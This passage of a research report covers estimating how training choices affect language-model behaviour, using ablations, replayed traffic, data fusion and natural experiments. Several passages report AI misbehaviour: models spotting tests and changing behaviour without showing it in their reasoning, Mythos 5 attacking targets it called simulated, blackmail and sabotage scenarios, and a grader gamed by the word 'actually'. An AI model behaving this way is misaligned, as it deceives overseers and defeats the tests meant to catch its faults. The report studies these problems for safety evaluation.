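Filtering out the episodes in which the model mentions a test could leave only about 40 out of 1,000, if the rate is similar to the 96% in AISI's test. Some of those would still be unsuitable, because models can recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes interpretability work in which Anthropic's Mythos adjusted its behaviour in tests with no trace in its reasoning.

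Discarding episodes can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose the ratings have no effect on corrections, and both models leave 5% of mistakes uncorrected on the half of the test prompts that look artificial and 25% on the half that look natural. Suppose also that the ratings make a model more suspicious, so that the model trained with them mentions a test on every artificial prompt, while the other model never does. After the developer discards the suspicious episodes, the error rate is 25% for the model with ratings and 15% for the model without them. The developer could avoid this error by discarding both models' results on any prompt that either model suspects is a test. The remaining prompts may still differ from ordinary traffic in other ways.

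The developer should not dismiss bad behaviour just because the model wrote that the situation was unreal. For *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The investigators recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

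### When the test and the aim come apart

A developer may match the model, prompts and setting and still measure the wrong outcome. Kutasov and colleagues found a clear case of this while trying to reduce the blackmail described above. They trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different datasets. Their main test averaged results across three fictional scenarios in which a model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. They also ran a broader automated audit that covered other kinds of misbehaviour.

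| Training data added to Sonnet 4 | Amount of data | Misaligned actions in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, with good actions | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with ethical reasoning as well | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

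The last two rows have the same test score, but training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in the separate audit. The model trained on advice had the best overall audit result of the models compared, although its training data contained no cases in which the AI itself faced the dilemma. A researcher who saw only the test scores would have rated the two datasets as equally good.

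Production models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on scenarios like the test, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that training on the test is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without greatly reducing it.

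Pearl and Bareinboim describe a comparable problem in medicine. Once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, drug makers look for ways to lower cholesterol directly, and the new drugs may change how cholesterol responds to treatment. Using the old data on cholesterol and heart disease may then lead to the wrong answer for the new population. A test score similarly stands in for general behaviour, and training on cases like those in the test changes the score directly.

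Some of these failures occur because the test set doesn't cover the relevant prompts. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of examples of correcting false medical claims, and the share of medical mistakes left uncorrected falls from 17% to 2%. If medical claims make up 5% of the mistakes in real traffic and the training changes nothing else, the share of all mistakes left uncorrected in deployment falls by 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 percentage points. Reweighting the test results to match real traffic gives the right answer here, provided the test set also covers the other 95% of mistakes. Reweighting cannot correct faulty scoring, such as a grader that counts any reply containing the word "actually" as a correction when the model has learned to use the word while agreeing.

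Tests that the training team has never trained on are the best protection. Kutasov and colleagues chose the blackmail test for their later work partly because it was unlike the rest of their training data. A test protects less once a team starts using its scores to choose data, so the developer needs to keep some tests in reserve. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledge that their tests and audits cover a limited set of failures.

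### Using real traffic and released models

Running the ablation models on logged prompts solves two of these problems fairly well. The prompts come from real use, so their mix matches deployment, and they contain few cues that a model could use to recognise a test. In the OpenAI replay study described earlier, GPT-5.2 judged replayed conversations to be tests far less often than it did conventional evaluations. However, replay cannot make a small model behave like a large one, and any fault in the grader still affects the results.

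If outcomes depend on users, the developer may be able to divide the work between two sets of models. Suppose small models, with and without ratings, have gone through a trial with real users, while large models have only answered logged prompts. The diagram has a selection node at the first reply M but none at the users' reaction to it. Then

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_m P(y | do(x), m) P*(m | do(x)).

The estimate combines users' reactions from the trial of the small models with replies from the large models. Suppose the small models behave as in the earlier fused example, where ratings raised acceptance by 40 points and uncorrected endings were 25 points more common after an acceptance than after a correction, giving an effect of 10 points. If ratings raise acceptance only from 30% to 40% in the large models, the effect in deployment is 0.1 × 25 = 2.5 points. This is still a fused estimate, so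 it assumes that users react the same way to a given kind of reply from a small or a large model. The developer does not need a trial of the large models, but still has to train one with ratings and one without.

Most developers will train only the version they intend to release, and can then compare its behaviour in use with the forecast from the ablations. Kutasov and colleagues describe this as the last step of Anthropic's standard process, in which staff run ablations, check a solution on a held-out test, and then apply it to a large run and watch for both the expected improvement and unexpected side effects. Hsu and Arnesen report that OpenAI has begun to track the gap between evaluations and real use directly.

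Comparing the released model with its forecast tests the forecast for that version only, not the effect of the training change. Suppose the ablations predict that 17% of mistakes will go uncorrected with ratings and 11% without, and the released model, trained with ratings, leaves 20% uncorrected. The effect could still be 6 points, as predicted, if the large model is 3 points worse whatever its reward, or it could be 9 points if the forecast for the version without ratings was right.

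By repeating the check over many releases, the developer could learn how large its forecasting errors usually are and widen its margins accordingly. Subtracting the average past error from the next forecast would be less safe, because the Fable results suggest that the gap between test and use can change between versions. A second full-size run without the ratings would test the effect itself. With one run of each kind and a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between them would have a standard error of 4.2 points. That is precise enough to reveal a large failure of transport, but not to distinguish an effect of 6 points from one of 9.

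## How estimates made without retraining compare with retraining

Few developers can afford extra full-size runs to measure one effect, so researchers have looked for ways to infer the effects of training choices from existing models and data. Researchers have checked some of these estimates by retraining models, and the results give some idea of how far a developer can trust an estimate that nobody has checked.

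### Comparing models from different developers

Liu, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws*, treated the open models of 2019 to 2024 as one large release history. They catalogued the size, architecture and training data of 92 models with 11 million to 110 billion parameters, then fitted a machine-learning model that predicts scores on 12 benchmarks from these features. The extra features reduced the average prediction error by 3% to 28%, depending on the benchmark, compared with using only model size and the amount of training data.

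Next, they looked at how much each feature changed the predictions. When code made up more than about 20% to 25% of the training data, models tended to write better programs but did worse on several tests of language and common sense. A share of 15% to 25% seemed to balance the two. In a result closer to the running example, models that wrote more web-like text tended to score lower on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

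That second result relies on text the models wrote, because many developers do not publish their data mix. Liu and colleagues had each model write 5,000 to 10,000 passages from an empty prompt and sorted them by type. Among models with a known mix, the share of web-like passages had a correlation of 0.92 with the share of web pages in the training data. But a model's writing may also reflect how its developer filtered the web pages or whether they added synthetic text.

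Developers who choose different data usually differ in other ways too, and the year of training is an obvious confounder. If older models used more web data and were less truthful for other reasons, web data would look harmful even if it had no effect. An analyst could adjust for the year, but not for unrecorded differences in developers' care or skill.

Developers also often train models of several sizes on the same data, so there are fewer independent choices of data than models. Models that turned out badly may never have been released, and no analysis of released models can correct for that. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problems of selection and timing, and write that causal claims require experiments.

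In a small experiment of this kind, they trained models with 460 million parameters on different data mixes to check two predictions. The first was that about 8% code is best for language tasks alone and 15% to 25% is best for balancing language with programming. The second was that more web data makes models less truthful. The results largely agreed with both, except that a model trained on 50% web data had a slightly better loss on TruthfulQA than one trained on 30%, although accuracy fell, as predicted.

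This agreement is encouraging, but it checks only the direction of the effects and the rough location of an optimum, not the size of the effects. Each model was trained on only 10 billion tokens, a tenth of the amount its learning-rate schedule was designed for. The agreement about code is also weaker evidence than it looks, because earlier controlled experiments had already suggested a code share of about 25%.

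*Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) tested correlations by using them to choose training data. In its larger experiment, a model trained on the chosen text beat one trained on a random sample in 7 of 8 tasks. Correlations can therefore help a developer find better data even if they do not show the effect of any single change.

### Simulating an ablation

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine*, used only one family of models, Pythia. These open models were trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 datasets that includes Wikipedia, court opinions and biomedical papers. For a legal argument about copyright, the researchers wanted to know how well Pythia would predict the text of each dataset if its developers had left that dataset out of training.

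They assumed that a model predicts a passage better when its training data contain more passages like it. For a typical passage from dataset i, they counted the similar passages in a sample of the Pile, N_i, and fitted

loss_i = α + β log N_i

to the 22 datasets. If n_i of the similar passages come from dataset i itself, leaving that dataset out reduces the count to N_i − n_i. The predicted change in loss is therefore

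β [log(N_i − n_i) − log N_i].

Since β is the same for every dataset, the ranking of the predicted effects depends only on the share of the text similar to each dataset that comes from the dataset itself. The predicted effect is 22 times as large when that share is 90% as when it is 10%. For most datasets the predicted effect was small, because the rest of the Pile contained plenty of similar text. The largest effects were for the court opinions and the biomedical papers.

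The regression uses differences between datasets to predict what would happen to one dataset if its neighbours were removed from the training data. Those differences can have other causes. For example, court opinions might be easy to predict because they repeat standard phrases rather than because the Pile contains so many of them. Wei and colleagues warn that any causal reading of the regression "should be met with skepticism". They recommend using it to choose which real ablations to run, and they did not retrain Pythia to check the predictions.

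### An early causal graph for training data

Within a single model, researchers can compare thousands of facts, some of which appear in its training text far more often than others, but they can't compare training with ratings to training without them. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) used comparisons between facts in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* to study older models such as BERT, which fill in missing words. They asked, for example, whether a model completes a sentence about Barack Obama's birthplace with the place that occurs most often alongside his name.

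They drew a causal graph that runs from facts and their wording, through counts in the training text, to the model's prediction, and used d-separation to find which variables to adjust for. For this question, the treatment is whether a candidate answer is the one that occurs most often with the subject, and the outcome is whether the model predicts that answer. In their graph, the adjustment formula from the traffic example needs only one variable, the number of sentences that mention both the subject and the answer, grouped into five bands.

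To make the comparison fairer, Elazar and colleagues paired each most frequent answer with the next most frequent one for the same subject and sentence. They also included sentences in which the frequent answer is probably wrong. For example, Apple makes the Safari browser, but "Apple" is not the right answer to "Who bought Safari?"

| Estimated effect on the model's choice of answer | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
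|---|---|---|
| The answer occurs most often with the subject | 18.5 points | 5.8 points |
| The answer occurs most often with the sentence's wording | 12.4 points | 16.6 points |
| The exact statement appears in the training text | 3.0 points | 5.4 points |

In 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, the first effect averaged 17.8 points with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the result does not depend on a single seed. But all 25 versions were trained on the same text, so a hidden confounder would bias all of them in the same way. For example, a famous place may occur more often with a given person and also be a more likely answer from any model whose prediction is uncertain. Elazar and colleagues describe the assumption of no hidden confounders as strong and untestable. They left sensitivity analysis to future work and suggested that retraining could validate their results on exact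 statements.

### Editing the data and training again

Nadkarni and colleagues, whose work on OLMo 2 illustrated the problem of multiple treatment versions, present their experiments as a general three-stage procedure.

1. **Select test items.** The researcher picks items on which the model shows the behaviour at a known point in training, such as facts that it has just learned.
2. **Match documents to the items.** The matching rule expresses a hypothesis, for example that the model learns a fact from documents that mention both of its terms.
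3. **Edit the documents and retrain.** The researcher goes back to the checkpoint before those documents, trains again on the edited data, and compares the results.

A retraining test has to compare the edited run with another run on the unedited data, not with the original model. The researchers selected only items that the original model answered correctly, so it scored 100% on them. When they repeated the same training on the same data, accuracy on sets of exam questions was only 78% to 90%. A researcher who compared the edited run with the original model would therefore have attributed 10 to 22 points of ordinary variation to the edits.

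The first case study was about facts such as the capital of France. Removing the documents that mentioned both terms of a fact reduced learning but did not prevent it. Nadkarni and colleagues also moved such documents forward from the next stretch of training. The model then learned more of the facts early in every setting they tried, but never all of them.

The second case study measured gender bias using sentences that mention two professions and a pronoun. The model has to work out which profession the pronoun refers to. The researchers defined bias as the difference in accuracy between pronouns that fit a profession's stereotype and pronouns that do not. They changed the gender of the pronouns in training documents that mentioned the relevant professions. Bias fell in both sizes of model, for both stereotypically male and female professions.

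The third used exam questions, which often have no pair of terms to search for. For each question, Nadkarni and colleagues replaced the 1,000 documents that a search method ranked as most relevant. They used two search methods, one that matched keywords and one that compared *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.

| Model and test | Accuracy after training on the original data again | Keyword matches replaced | Embedding matches replaced |
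|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, MMLU (57 subjects) | 89.8% | 76.0% | 86.0% |
| 1 billion parameters, OpenBookQA (science) | 88.7% | 70.2% | 78.0% |
| 1 billion parameters, SciQ (science) | 89.8% | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| 7 billion parameters, MMLU | 84.8% | 46.8% | 57.1% |
| 7 billion parameters, OpenBookQA | 78.0% | 65.3% | 70.0% |
| 7 billion parameters, SciQ | 80.6% | 50.6% | 55.0% |

Always giving the most common answer would score 25% to 28%, so the models still learned a good deal from the remaining documents. Removing the keyword matches lowered scores more in all six comparisons, so the simpler keyword search may be better for a developer who wants to remove text that teaches a particular behaviour.

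These results support the earlier finding that models learn to associate terms that occur together, but they also show that recent co-occurrences are only part of the explanation. Nadkarni and colleagues suggest that a model may also draw on earlier training data or connect facts stated in separate documents. Co-occurrence counts are only a rough measure of the relevant text, because many documents that mention both terms do not state the fact.

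The two studies agree on the direction of the effect, but the retraining does not confirm the size of Elazar and colleagues' estimates, because the studies estimated different quantities in different models. Elazar and colleagues' 18.5 points is the effect of being the object that appears most often with a subject throughout BERT's training, averaged over sentences that include many with a different correct answer. Nadkarni and colleagues measured the effect of removing documents from a few hundred steps of OLMo 2's training.

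### Natural experiments within a training run

Ordinary training already involves some random choices, which researchers can use without retraining. For example, the Pile's test set is a random sample of documents from each dataset, held out of training. Pythia's training data therefore included some Wikipedia articles three times and left out other, similar ones. Wei and colleagues compared up to 1,000 documents per dataset and found that Pythia predicted the Wikipedia articles in its training data hardly any better than the held-out ones.

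This comparison is much stronger evidence than the simulated ablations, but because it randomly holds out single documents, it cannot show the effect of removing many similar ones together. Removing one court opinion makes little difference when the model learns the same phrases from thousands of others. Removing all of them could still make a large difference.

#### The order of the training data

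The order in which a model reads its data provides another natural experiment. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, define memorisation as the effect of training on a text on the model's ability to predict that text. They estimate it with *difference-in-differences*, a method from economics:

effect = (trained texts after − trained texts before) − (held-out texts after − held-out texts before).

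Suppose the model correctly predicts 40% of the words in a batch of texts just before training on it and 44% afterwards. Over the same period, its accuracy on held-out texts rises from 43% to 45%. The estimated effect is 4 − 2 = 2 points. Comparing only the final figures would give −1 point, because the held-out texts were easier to begin with.

The method relies on *parallel trends*, the assumption that accuracy on the batch would have risen by as much as accuracy on the held-out texts if the model had not trained on the batch. It also assumes that training on a text has no effect before it happens. Random shuffling makes parallel trends plausible because each batch is then a random sample of the data. Parallel trends are doubtful if a developer saves its best data for the end of training, because the model might have improved faster on those texts even without training on them.

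Lesci and colleagues applied the method to Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Larger models memorised more and forgot less. After a model was trained on a text, its memorisation of that text faded for about 25,000 steps and then levelled off. At the end of the first pass through the data, memorisation was strongest for the most recent texts. They conclude that if developers do not want a text memorised, they should place it early in training. Pythia's developers had found that timing made no difference, and Lesci and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different measures and statistical methods.

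A randomised experiment later supported the advice to place such text early. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of new models, randomly choosing how many times to insert each text, from zero to 256. In six models with 1 billion parameters each, they inserted the texts at different stages of training. The models could forget texts that appeared only early in training.

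This is the clearest case here of retraining supporting an estimate made without it, but the two agree only on the direction of the effect. Hubble's inserted texts often appeared many times in training, whereas most of Pythia's texts appeared once.

Hubble also tested model size and corpus size, which are fixed within a single run. Its main experiment was a full factorial with two model sizes, two corpus sizes, and training data with or without the insertions. Models memorised the same text less well when it was part of a larger corpus. Because the training data with insertions contained thousands of random ones, a few runs provided many comparisons. The insertions could affect one another, so Wei and colleagues checked for this by training three more models, each with only one category of inserted text.

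#### Cutoffs

Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Estimation of Tokenisation Bias*, used an arbitrary cutoff instead of random order. Before training, developers build a vocabulary of words and word fragments, often by ranking candidates and keeping, for example, the first 32,000. Lesci and colleagues compared candidates just above the cutoff with those just below it, a method called *regression discontinuity*. It assumes that, without the cutoff, the model's ability to predict a candidate would change smoothly with the candidate's rank.

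Inclusion in the vocabulary made a string more than 17 times as probable in a model with 57 million parameters, and about 2.7 times as probable in one with 850 million. Developers could use the same method for data filters that keep every document above some quality score, by comparing documents on either side of the threshold.

#### Why approval ratings are a harder case

Lesci and colleagues point out that retraining estimates an average over a family of models, whereas their methods estimate an effect in one model. A developer who wants to know about future runs needs the average, and a natural experiment in one run does not capture the variation between runs.

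Spillover is a bigger problem. Suppose a developer leaves the ratings out of the reward for a random half of topics. The model then leaves 17% of mistakes uncorrected on topics with ratings and 16% on the others, because a habit of agreeing with users spreads between topics. A model trained without any ratings leaves 11% uncorrected on both. Comparing topics within the run therefore gives an effect of 1 point, although the ratings raised the overall share of uncorrected mistakes by 5.5 points. These methods work better for memorisation of a particular text, because much of the effect stays with that text.

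### A direct test of data fusion

None of these studies combined logs with ablations to predict the effect of a training change and then trained full-size models to check the prediction. A developer could do this as follows.

1. Before the full-size training begins, write down the effect to be estimated, the causal graph, the data sources, the formula and the predicted effect with its margin of error. Also record what simpler methods predict, such as the raw difference in the logs and the small-model ablation on its own.
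2. Train several full-size models with the ratings and several without them, changing nothing else.
3. Assign users to these models at random and measure the same outcome that the formula predicts.
4. Compare the measured effect with each prediction.

Fixing the graph before seeing the retraining result is essential, because an analyst who knew the result could find reasons to prefer whichever graph came closest to it. In the earlier fused example, the chain gave an effect of 10 points with one log and 6 with another, and allowing for a direct effect gave 14. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* includes a preregistration, a plan written before the experiment it describes, so the practice has a precedent in this field.

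The developer should also measure the intermediate steps, because errors in them can cancel out. The earlier fused estimate of 10 points multiplied a 40-point rise in first-reply acceptance by a 25-point difference in uncorrected endings. If the true figures are 20 and 50 points, the effect is also 10 points, so the prediction is correct even though both of its parts are wrong. The same formula could then fail badly for the next training change.

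A test with few runs would be a weak check on the size of the effect. With three full-size runs per group and the standard deviation of 3 points used earlier, the gap between prediction and result has a margin of about ±7 points, so a prediction of 10 points would be compatible with any result between 3 and 17. But the same six runs could show which of two methods is more accurate if their predictions are far apart. In the traffic example, the estimate from the raw logs was a fall of 7.2 points in uncorrected mistakes, and the adjusted estimate was a rise of 6. The developer should therefore test a training change for which the methods give very different predictions.

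A version of this comparison that needs less compute would treat models with 1 billion parameters as the full-size models and take the ablations from much smaller ones. The developer could then test many training changes and learn how large the errors of fused estimates usually are. This would not show whether the estimates also hold for models of the size that people use.

Until someone runs such a test, the existing studies can stand in for parts of it.

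| Part of the test | Closest existing evidence | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Predict from existing models, then retrain | Liu and colleagues' models with 460 million parameters | User logs and a prediction of the size of the effect |
| Forecast behaviour, then compare with real use | OpenAI's replay study | A comparison between two versions of one training change |
| Compare an estimate with a known answer | The experiments on artificial languages and the resampled summarisation and coding benchmarks | Realistic training data in the first, real users in both |
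| Predict large models from small ones | *DataDecide* | Users, and behaviour such as correcting mistakes |

Meta's randomised trial of the Love reaction nearly supplied the experimental half of a test of data fusion. For such a trial to test data fusion, a developer would have to record a fused estimate beforehand and train more than one model for each weight.
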